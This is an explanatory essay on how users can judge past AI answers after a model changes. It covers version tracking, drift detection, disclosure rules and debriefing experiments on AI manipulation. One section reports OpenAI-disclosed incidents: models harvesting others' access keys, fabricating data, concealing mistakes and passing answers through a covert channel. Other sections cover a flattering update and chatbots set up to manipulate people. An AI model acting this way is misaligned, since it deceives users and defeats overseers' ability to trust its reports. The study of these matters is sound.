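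Users sometimes try to find out by asking the chatbot which model it is. Vasilyev's month shows that this is unreliable. Sonnet's stated cutoff date changed together with its behaviour, but Opus gave the same cutoff date throughout its unusual days. Users would also have to ask on the day they received the answer, because a chatbot asked in December about an answer from September would at best describe the December version.

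A careful user can at best keep a log. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) had to do this in *Test Before You Deploy* because they tested Claude models through the web interface, which shows no fixed version identifier. They recorded the visible model name and the time of each reply, and they describe the result as approximate. Developers can keep a better record by requesting a named snapshot and storing the model name returned with each response, although that name is also the provider's own statement.

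### How outsiders detect a change

People outside the companies can sometimes supply the missing dates by testing a model repeatedly. In the best-known early measurement, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The share of its generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti and colleagues write that this happened "without any version change", while Vasilyev describes it as a comparison of two versions. Both descriptions fit for a person who knew the model only as "GPT-4", since the version changed and the name didn't. The measure was narrow, because code that fails to run as delivered may need only a small repair. Dima, Foulds and colleagues note in *You've Changed* (2025) that performance improved on some of the study's tasks.

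Cen and colleagues later tested more often, in a study Vasilyev cites. They queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season and found that answers changed both gradually and abruptly. Some of the abrupt changes matched no known update.

Daily testing with long lists of questions is expensive, so Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper method. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible token before choosing each one. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities. They repeat this several times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, and compare the averages with those from an earlier date. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they pool the two sets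 of readings, split them at random many times, and count how often the split produces a gap at least as large.

In their tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method that uses exam questions. They checked 189 API connections every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The makers' files for these models are public, so many of the changes probably came from the companies running the models. But the method can't confirm this because it shows only that something changed.

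Only 23% of the connections that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to many providers, return the probabilities that this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this problem by searching for prompts on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output. Its test covered 131 connections from 34 providers. Dima and colleagues instead compare features of ordinary text, such as its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary. They had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, as well as news stories and tweets. Their method could tell the models apart, but it needs large collections of text, so it doesn't suit a user who wants to know the origin of a single saved reply.

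All of these methods need readings from before and after the change, so they only work if somebody was already monitoring the right model. They also work mainly on APIs, and the Grok case shows that a chat product can change while the API stays the same. Knowing when a model changed also doesn't establish whether the new version was worse. Outside detection can therefore show users that a period deserves attention, but the company still has to explain what was wrong with the answers.

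A company's explanation of a flaw can be quite specific. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to "keep final responses to 100 words or less". Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. For someone with an old answer, the instruction's wording is more useful than the 3% figure because it points to a likely defect. An explanation Claude Code gave during those four days may have left out something important to stay short.

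### When a fault reached only some answers

Users can't tell from dates alone which answers a flaw touched if it affected only some of the answers from that period. For example, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025. According to Chishti and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's postmortem, three bugs affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the API. One misrouted requests and affected at most 16% of them. Another corrupted the output and inserted stray characters from outside the basic English character set.

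The two bugs differed in how easily users could tell which replies were affected. Someone who found odd characters in a saved reply had direct evidence of the fault. A misrouted request could produce a reply that looked normal, so the user knew only that the chance it had been misrouted was at most about one in six. Frequent users could be fairly sure they had received at least one bad reply. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent ten requests would have had an 83% chance of at least one going astray. But requests from the same person may well have tended to take the same route, which would have concentrated the bad replies among fewer people.

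Anthropic's bugs did not cause flattery, but suppose that in the coffee-cart example 16% of requests had gone to the flattering version and the rest to the normal one. An approval would then have a 28% chance of coming from the flattering version, and an approved plan would have a 57% chance of being sound, compared with 66% without the fault. With the same stakes as before, going ahead unchecked brings 708 on average and checking first brings 639, so a user who knows only the overall share should not pay for the check. But more than a quarter of the people with an approval got it from the flattering version, and they would do better to check.

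An announcement that 16% of requests were affected gives every user the same advice, which is wrong for some of them. Labeling each affected answer would fix that. Anthropic must have counted or estimated the affected requests to publish that share, so it may have been able to identify at least some of them.

Chishti and colleagues may have seen a similar fault in a small test. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all their checks on one day and failed a security-related check on the next, while Sonnet 4.5 was stable on both days. They suggest an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause. Chance is at least as plausible, since they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw other results vary between identical runs. A single user who notices that a chatbot "got worse" has even less evidence about the cause.

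### When a company should have to disclose a change

Regulation could require companies to publish more, but the rules would need to define which changes count. EU guidance on AI uses phrases such as "substantial modification", and its only numerical threshold is for the amount of computing used to modify a model, which is almost none for a new system prompt. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

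A capability trigger would require the company to repeat its full safety evaluation when a change moves a model's results on standard tests past some threshold, clearly alters what it refuses to do, or gives it a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require the company to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts change measurably. A component trigger would require the company to publicly log any change to the parts around the model, such as the system prompt, safety filters or routing rules, within a set time, even if no one had noticed a difference.

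The component trigger would probably have helped most in April 2025, because it would have covered OpenAI's unlogged change to the system prompt and requires no judgment about how much the answers changed. The drift trigger would have detected the flattery only if some of the fixed prompts had invited it. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies may also tune a model to stay steady on the test prompts while it drifts elsewhere. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders prompts that the company hasn't seen. Their thresholds are illustrations, and nobody has tried the scheme on a real provider.

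Outsiders would also need permission to test the models. According to the Scorecard, six of the nine providers have terms of service that either forbid benchmarking (testing a model against a standard set of tasks) or ban competing uses in words broad enough to discourage benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

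Even complete logs would solve only part of Ana's problem. They would give her the date of each change, but a person who asked during a gradual rollout would still have to guess which version answered, unless ChatGPT also marked each reply with its version.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI has voluntarily committed to disclosing misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it. In early September 2026, after reports that its AI agents had misbehaved on the public internet, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI writes that it has tried to share findings of misalignment to inform researchers, AI developers, policymakers and the general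 public.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, and an employee who is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI promises to report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, typically those that involve other organisations, take longer, though OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. Security or legal obligations can also delay the details. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary".

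OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board to exchange answers. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), reported that all six involved unreleased or internal models. If so, the public has no past answers from these models to re-check.

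One of the six is a borderline case. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances of the model aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. Developers were using a model of that name by July 2026, two months before the report. A user with a table of historical figures from Sol could reasonably wonder whether any were invented. Behaviour during training doesn't show whether or how often the released version did the same, so the report is a reason to check important figures against their source, but not to assume they are false.

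The deadlines also can't speed up the discovery of a problem. By Fried and Sabin's account, the earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI told the public. Speed was not the main problem in the sycophancy case. OpenAI published both of its statements within four days of starting the rollback, faster than the new framework requires. Someone who asked ChatGPT for advice on Thursday 24 April, while the update was still rolling out, could have read both statements by the end of the following week without being able to look up which version had answered.

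## What people do with an AI's answers when its bias is revealed afterwards

In four experiments from 2026, participants used an AI that researchers had set up to push them in one direction, and the researchers told them about it afterwards. This put them in roughly the position Ana would be in if she had found out for certain that the flattering version wrote Saturday's reply. They didn't have to read a changelog or work out which version had answered.

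The experiments measured different things after the debrief. In one, people rated the AI's advice again. In another, they could reconsider a choice, and in two others they reported an opinion or a belief.

### Ratings of the advice

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice. Participants first rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then picked a topic from the statements they had found least convincing and been least sure about. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had secret instructions to steer each person towards a harmful aim related to the topic. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. Each participant sent seven to ten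 messages.

The chat window began to flag manipulative messages for 238 of the participants after the chatbot's third reply. Each flag named the tactic, highlighted the wording and described the aim it might serve. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat window, so they more closely resemble ChatGPT's users in April 2025. The unflagged group's belief in the statement moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 3.3 points for the people who saw the flags.

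After the chat, all participants rated the advice on five seven-point scales. Smith and colleagues then told them that the chatbot had followed instructions to manipulate them, and what its hidden aim was. Participants rated the advice again straight away.

| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | No flags, before debrief | No flags, after | Flags, before debrief | Flags, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
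| It was well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| It was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| It could help | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

After the debrief, people who had seen no flags lowered their accuracy rating by 0.98 points and their intention to act by 0.61. The drop in the accuracy rating is informative because the debrief included nothing about whether any of the advice was right. People inferred from the chatbot's aim that its advice was less accurate, which is how an undercutting defeater should work. The higher bias rating is weaker evidence because participants had just read that the chatbot was biased.

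Even after the debrief, the group without flags rated the advice's accuracy at almost exactly the middle of the scale. The ratings varied widely, so some people probably still thought the advice was accurate while others had rejected it.

Learning about the manipulation afterwards had less effect than seeing it flagged during the chat. The debrief closed 85% of the gap between the two groups' initial ratings of accuracy, but only 60% of the gap in their willingness to act on the advice. After the debrief, people who had seen no flag were therefore still more willing to use the advice than those who had seen one were before their own debrief.

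The item asked about plans to act on "at least some of this advice", so a person who rejected most of the advice but kept one harmless tip could reasonably still agree. Smith and colleagues did not follow participants to see what they did, so the responses show stated plans rather than reliance.

The researchers also didn't ask participants to rate the original statement again after the debrief. Participants had last rated it right after the chat, so nobody knows how much of the 15.3-point shift remained. Someone could have rated the advice inaccurate and still believed that overwork is worthwhile.

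### Keeping a choice or giving it up

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers randomly labelled as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, and promoted those books in different ways.

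One group used a search page that listed sponsored books first. A second used a chatbot that also listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups used chatbots instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One promoted them aggressively without disclosing it, another did so just as aggressively but with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the third tried to persuade people without their noticing. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

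Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers explained the experiment, showed which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. The second decision determined what each person would receive. After collecting the data, the researchers learned of a logistical problem that forced them to pay out the book's price instead of giving the book.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Kept their book before the debrief | Kept it after |
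|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 27% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels | 56% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtly persuasive chatbot | 41% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

After the debrief, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop could be due to chance. The drop was about 4 points larger in the persuasion groups (margin of error roughly ±2.5 points), so the debrief very probably affected people more when a chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

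The five-point figure seems small partly because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 460 people in the persuasion groups who first kept their book, 73 switched to the dollar, or about one in six. In the search group, about one in thirteen made the same switch. Only 11 people in the persuasion groups switched from the dollar to the book.

Salvi and colleagues call the effect modest and conclude that most people stood by their choice. Most did, but this doesn't show that people corrected too little. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was no worse than any other. The debrief gave people less reason to trust the chatbot's praise without giving them a reason to dislike the book, so they needed to discount only whatever appeal the praise had added.

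People may have corrected for nearly all of the AI's influence after the debrief. Before it, 38% of people in the persuasion groups kept their book, compared with 33% in the search group. Afterwards, the figures were 33% and 32%. The first gap is small enough to be chance, so this is only a hint, but the finding that "five in six kept their book" is compatible with a nearly complete correction.

It is less clear whether the right people changed their minds, because the published figures combine people who had picked a sponsored book with people who had picked another one. The people with other books had resisted the chatbot, which often talked down the books it wasn't promoting, so they had no good reason to change. Some of them may still have given up books the chatbot had never recommended. The drop was 5.2 points with both the subtle chatbot and the pushier one, although far fewer people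 had picked a sponsored book with the subtle one. If only people with sponsored books had reacted, and equally strongly with both chatbots, the drop with the subtle one would have been about 3.5 points. The margins of error are nearly 3 points, though, so the difference could be chance.

Participants in the group with labels knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and they could see which ones. They learned little new about their own book from the debrief, but the share who kept it still fell by 5 points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debrief, which presented the study as one about manipulation by AI, gave people more information than the labels had. It may also have irritated them. Under either explanation, people were responding to the debrief's description of the chatbot's behaviour, and a company that announces a flaw also has to choose how to describe it.

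These choices were probably easy to reverse. In a trial run that offered $2, almost everyone took the money, even though the average book cost $7.40. At $1, many participants must have been close to indifferent, so a small loss of confidence could change their decision. Unlike Ana with her deposit, they also gave up nothing they had already paid for.

### An opinion that outlasted the warning

An AI can influence someone's opinion while helping them write about it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without AI help to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

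Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. People wrote about a social issue while an assistant suggested ways to continue their sentences that favoured one side. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

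A survey after the task showed that participants' opinions had moved towards the assistant's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly 0.5 points on a five-point scale, which also occurred in people who didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants found the suggestions reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

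The researchers also warned people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that neither warning prevented the shift. The warning after writing is the closest of the four debriefs to OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, since both gave people information about the source but none about the subject itself.

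The experiments don't show that such a warning has no effect at all, because they could have missed a small one. For example, if 400 people had received each treatment and their opinions typically varied by one point, the experiments could easily have missed a reduction of less than 0.2 points, which is two-fifths of the whole shift.

Second, the warnings may have been too vague. Particle.news says they were about "possible" bias or misinformation. Reading that an assistant might be biased gives people less reason to reconsider than reading that it was biased and in which direction.

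Third, these participants wrote an argument themselves with the assistant's help, rather than just receiving an answer. Digital Watch reports that the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that the researchers attribute the effect to people writing the biased views themselves. An opinion that someone has put into their own words may be harder to change than one they only read. The result may therefore apply better to the many people who use chatbots to draft emails and essays than to someone who asked a single question.

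### A belief that a rebuttal reversed

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that a correction could more than undo an AI's influence. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI that argued for or against the theory.

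Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all of its safeguards. When arguing for a theory, the model was told to make the strongest possible case and was allowed to invent evidence. About 27% of its checkable supporting claims were clearly false. The conversations typically lasted about five minutes and raised belief by 13.6 points, from an average of 55.

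Everyone the AI had persuaded to believe a theory then went through a two-stage debrief. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then had a second conversation with GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first and instructions to rebut each false claim.

After both stages, belief was 19.2 points lower than it had been right after the first conversation, and 5.8 points lower than at the start. Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o. The first conversation raised belief by 11.9 points and the debrief lowered it by 15.4, to 3.2 points below the start. (The figures don't add up exactly because Costello and colleagues adjusted some of them for people's starting beliefs.)

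One participant in Study 2 was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the AI supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the second conversation, in which they learned, among other things, that the AI had made things up and that the trails are condensation. This was an extreme case, but it shows how much the second conversation could add by explaining the trails as well as disclosing the invention.

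A notice that only removed the AI's support should have returned belief to about its starting level. Belief fell further because the second conversation also gave people reasons to think the theory was false, which makes it a rebutting defeater as well as an undercutting one. Such reasons were available for nearly all the theories, since a fact-check classified 91% of them as false. For Ana, the equivalent would be a message from OpenAI that listed the wrong figures in Saturday's reply and corrected them.

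This also makes it hard to tell whether the first conversation still influenced people at the end. In Study 1, people who had heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting belief, while those who had heard the case for it and then the correction finished 5.8 points below. The smaller drop may mean that some of the earlier persuasion survived. But the second conversation may also have been less persuasive than a full argument against the theory, because it was meant to correct particular claims.

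Costello and colleagues measured belief before the first conversation, after it, and after the whole debrief. They did not measure it between the written notice and the second conversation, and no group received the notice alone, so it is unclear how much of any change in belief during the debrief came from the notice.

Study 4, which used four newer models, provides partial evidence. Everyone in it had the corrective conversation, including people whom the AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory. The AI had been allowed to invent evidence against the theory as well as for it. These people still had low belief in the theory after the correction, so they did not simply reverse whatever the AI had told them. They kept a conclusion that was usually right, although some of the arguments for it may have been false.

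In Study 2, the same snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, first misled people and then corrected them. They accepted its corrections even though they had just confirmed that an AI had probably told them falsehoods. People evidently judged the corrections on more than their source's record.

### When there is nothing false to rebut

A claim-by-claim rebuttal works only if there are false claims to rebut. When Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments in Study 3, clearly false claims fell to about 6% of the total, but the model still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points.

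Even without that instruction, the AI could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so it did not depend on falsehoods. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in Studies 1 and 2, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not much less than the overall averages. Someone who tried to correct such a conversation by checking each statement would find few errors.

The same applies to a flattering reply in which every fact is true. The large effect Costello and colleagues found is therefore good evidence about correcting invented claims but weaker evidence about correcting a one-sided answer.

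### Ratings, choices and beliefs compared

Together, the experiments suggest that people readily lower their rating of an AI's answers but rarely change a choice, and that they give up a belief mainly when someone rebuts the specific claims behind it.

| Experiment | What people learned afterwards | What they reported or chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, group without flags | The chatbot's hidden aim | Accuracy of the advice, 1 to 7 | 4.91 before, 3.93 after |
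| Smith and colleagues, group without flags | The chatbot's hidden aim | Plan to act on the advice, 1 to 7 | 4.24 before, 3.63 after |
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion groups | Which books were sponsored, and why | Keeping a book or taking $1 | About 38% kept it before, 33% after |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant's bias | Opinion on a social issue, 1 to 5 | Shift of about 0.5, which the warning did not prevent |
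| Costello and colleagues, Study 1 | That claims were probably false, then a rebuttal of each | Belief in a conspiracy theory, 0 to 100 | Up 13.6, then down 19.2 |
| Costello and colleagues, Study 2 | The same | The same | Up 11.9, then down 15.4 |

The evidence is strongest for the difference between ratings and plans, because Smith and colleagues measured both in the same people after the same debrief. Accuracy ratings fell by about 0.6 standard deviations and plans to act on the advice by about 0.3, based on the variation in people's first ratings. So people became more critical of the advice than reluctant to use it. However, this is the only one of the four experiments in which people rated the AI's answers both before and after a debrief.

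The claim that people seldom change their choices also rests on one experiment, and "seldom" should be judged against how many people had reason to change. One in six gave up their book, but perhaps only about that many had kept it because of the chatbot. The appropriate share could be much larger in other situations. For example, if people had stopped a medicine because a chatbot invented a drug interaction, nearly all of them should reconsider after learning this.

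The claim about beliefs is the weakest part of the pattern because it depends on comparing two different experiments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave a warning without a rebuttal and found no clear effect, while Costello and colleagues gave a notice with a rebuttal and found a large one. But the first experiment concerned policy opinions that no fact-check can settle, such as whether people convicted of felonies should vote, while the second concerned factual claims. People also wrote their own arguments in the first experiment and mostly read the AI's in the second. Costello and colleagues' participants had to confirm that they understood the notice, and then had a whole second conversation. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

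The flags in Smith and colleagues' chat window are some evidence against the pattern. The flags were criticisms of how the chatbot argued and contained no facts about overwork or money, yet they reduced the shift in belief by 78%. Information about the source can therefore protect a belief without a rebuttal, at least when it arrives during the conversation. Timing alone probably doesn't explain this effect, because the early warnings in the autocomplete experiments didn't produce it. A flag on a particular sentence may work better than a general statement that an assistant is biased.

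A direct test would randomly give people misled by an AI a notice about the AI's bias, a rebuttal of its claims, both, or neither. If the notice alone returned their beliefs to the starting level, an announcement like OpenAI's could work for anyone who read it and knew it applied to their answer. If only the rebuttal did, a company would have to tell users which claims were wrong.

### Other explanations for the changes

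Some participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers. Smith's, Salvi's and Costello's participants answered a question, read that an AI had misled them, and then answered it again. Most people in that position could guess that they were expected to change their answer.

Costello and colleagues argue that participants' wish to please is not a serious problem, citing evidence that it has only small effects in online experiments. They also point out that in Study 4, conversations that raised belief in a conspiracy theory did little to make people more willing to post in support of it, whereas a wish to please should have affected both. These arguments are reasonable for the first conversation but apply less well to the debrief, where the researchers openly told people that the AI had probably misled them.

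People in the book experiment had more reason to choose what they wanted instead of what seemed expected of them, because their second decision determined what they would receive. But someone who barely preferred a book to a dollar could still give up the book and lose little. The autocomplete result also shows that people don't always respond to a warning in the way that seems expected.

The study's design may explain that result, however. Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared people who got a warning with people who didn't, and participants seem to have given their opinion only once after writing, so they had no recent answer to take back. The three experiments that asked the same people twice all found a change, and the one that compared separate groups did not. Asking twice may itself have produced some of the change. The search group in the book experiment gives an idea of how much,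 since it also decided again after a milder debrief and moved by only 1.2 points. Smith's experiment and Costello's first three studies have no similar group.

All the changes also happened within minutes. The book experiment typically took about 11 minutes, and Smith and colleagues' study took about half an hour. Participants still remembered the conversation, knew it was the source of their new belief, and had not yet relied on that belief for anything. Ana had four days between the reply and the news, and after some months many people would no longer know which of their beliefs came from the AI. The AI's influence might also have faded by then, so a delay doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. None of the four debriefs came late enough to test this, and Smith and colleagues list the single session as a limitation of their study.

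Researchers in the experiments also deliberately told the AI to favour one side, hide its aim or invent evidence, and the debriefs revealed this to varying degrees. OpenAI described its sycophantic update as an accident of training, and Smith and colleagues note that manipulation in real products more often emerges from training than from explicit instructions. People may well react more strongly to an AI that someone set up to deceive them than to one that went wrong by mistake. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop in their experiment as partly a reaction against manipulation. An announcement like OpenAI's would therefore probably lower ratings by less than the 0.98 points they measured.

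People could also keep more of the beliefs they got from a model if its bias was accidental, since it is much easier to assume that a flattering model had its facts right than to assume the same of one that invented evidence.

Finally, every debriefed participant received a message about the conversation they had just had. Most users of a flawed model version are not told about the flaw, and they would have to work out for themselves which old answers it affected. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten affected users heard of a flaw and could match it to an old answer, and that one in six of those gave up a choice based on that answer, as in the book experiment. Fewer than 2% of affected users would then give up such a choice.

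## Why beliefs can outlast trust in their source

Suppose Ana decides on Wednesday that Saturday's reply was flattery, but still expects the cart to earn back its cost within a year. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a person keeps believing something after learning that the evidence for it was worthless, and they began studying it long before chatbots existed. Several processes can cause it, and each would preserve a different part of an old AI answer.

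### False feedback about one's own ability

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked people to tell the real suicide note from the fake one in 25 pairs, a task they had never tried before. The researchers told some participants that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 10 right. The researchers then explained that they had set the scores in advance and assigned them at random.

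Because the scores were random, the praised and criticised participants must have been about equally skilled, so after the debrief the two groups should have rated themselves about equally. Instead, in two experiments, the praised participants still thought they had done better. In one of the experiments, observers who watched the feedback and overheard the debrief also kept their first impressions, so the participants' pride can't be the whole explanation.

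Some participants received a longer "process" debrief, which also explained how belief perseverance works. This generally removed their false views of themselves.

This experiment is the closest of the older ones to false praise from a chatbot. In one respect, its participants could discount the feedback more easily than Ana could, because the researchers told them outright that their scores were invented. OpenAI announced only that a version tended to flatter, so users had to work out whether it had flattered them. But the participants knew nothing else about their talent for judging suicide notes, whereas most people have other evidence about their business sense.

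Praise may also last longer than criticism. In a later experiment, researchers gave people false feedback on a word-identification task while others watched. After the researchers discredited feedback that a performer had succeeded, performers and observers still believed to the same degree that the performer was good at the task. When the discredited feedback was about failure, performers rated themselves higher than observers rated them, so the performers had given up more of the criticism. Users would therefore be slower to give up feedback from a version that mostly praises them.

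A person can evidently know that a criticism was made up and still feel bad about it. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) reports five studies in which people received false feedback that threatened their self-worth. Debriefs failed to undo the harm to their well-being, and some of it lasted a day or longer. The good mood from false praise may or may not last as long.

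Some of these results may have occurred because participants didn't believe the debrief. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, note that people who have just learned that an experimenter lied to them may suspect that the debrief is another trick. That suspicion would be reasonable, and it would look like perseverance in the data. It probably matters less when a company announces a flaw, since few users would suspect OpenAI of inventing one in its own product.

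### Reasons that people add themselves

Ross and colleagues' result makes more sense if people explain their feedback to themselves. Someone who hears that they got 24 pairs right may think of friends who confide in them and conclude that they are good at reading people. The debrief discredits the score, but they still remember those friends and so still have a reason to believe they read people well.

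In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested whether people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was made up. Some participants read two case studies suggesting that people who like taking risks make better firefighters, while others read two suggesting the opposite. Some participants also wrote an explanation of the relationship. Either one is easy to explain, since a bold firefighter might act when others hesitate and a cautious one might keep the crew safe. The researchers then revealed that the cases were fictitious. Many participants still believed in the relationship they had read about, and the results suggested that making up an explanation was part of the reason.

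This matters a great deal for AI answers because the user often helps to write them. Ana might have told ChatGPT about a busy station entrance with no café nearby, asked how to use it, and spent the evening turning the reply into a plan. By Wednesday, her confidence would rest partly on the station entrance, which is the same whichever version of GPT-4o was running. Some of her reasons may be good, but she looked for them because she had read in a flattering reply that the plan was sound, and she probably stopped before she reached the reasons against it.

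The autocomplete experiments fit this account, but they don't isolate the effect of explaining a view, because they did not compare how learning of the bias affected people who had explained the view and people who had only read it.

High confidence may also help false beliefs persist. *Updating false beliefs* (Olcaysoy Okten, 2023) examines "misplaced certainty" as a separate cause of belief perseverance. This is certainty that someone keeps without good grounds and despite contrary evidence. Agreeable chatbots seem well suited to producing it. In the number puzzle described earlier, users of an ordinary chatbot grew more confident in guesses that were mostly wrong.

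### The continued influence of a retracted claim

Belief perseverance concerns the conclusion someone drew. Psychologists also study the continued influence effect, in which a retracted claim itself tends to keep shaping a person's reasoning, often even when the person remembers the retraction.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert named the effect in 1994. Their participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that paint and gas cylinders had been stored carelessly in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Most could recall the correction, but many still referred to the paint and gas when answering questions such as why there had been so much smoke.

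The usual explanation is that people prefer a discredited cause to none, and the retraction of the paint and gas leaves them with no cause for the fire. People referred to the closet much less when Johnson and Seifert's correction also offered evidence of arson as another cause. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, similarly conclude from later research that a correction needs a coherent alternative explanation to remove the influence of the original claim.

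Ana's budget needs a figure for how soon the cart will pay for itself, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include one. She could delete "one year", but then the plan has no end date and she can't finish the calculation. A cart owner who tells her "about three years" gives her a replacement. Offering a replacement may also be partly why the corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments worked so well.

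Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of corrections, with about 6,500 participants, in a 2020 meta-analysis. On average, a false claim still had a small effect after it was corrected, only just distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked less well if the claim had come from a credible source, if people had met it several times, or if time had passed before the correction. All three will often be true of an AI answer that someone has trusted and reused for months. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, which is a reason for companies to announce flaws themselves.

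Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, also found that an outsider's demonstration that a scientific finding is wrong often isn't enough to end public belief in it. Whether the belief persists depends critically on what the finding's authors and the journal editors do.

### A week after the correction

Most of this research measures beliefs within a single session. Greenspan and Loftus waited about a week, so their two studies are more useful for judging how an announcement might work in ordinary life.

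In the first, students watched a 45-second video of a street theft and then took a memory test. Three-quarters of them got a test with leading questions. One asked about the hair of "the woman in the red jacket", although the jacket was gray. Another implied that the thief had taken a camera, although it was a wallet. The researchers debriefed only some of the students, and their final analysis covered 373 people. A week later, some of the debriefed students still chose the red jacket or the camera.

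The second study, with 439 participants, compared a typical debrief with a fuller one that explained how memory errors arise. When the fuller debrief also named the false details, the misleading questions no longer had an effect a week later, but they still did after a typical debrief. This is probably because people can't correct a memory if they don't know which one is wrong. The result also suggests that the results of the four AI debriefs, all measured within minutes, are a poor guide to what people would believe a week later, at least where the debrief was general.

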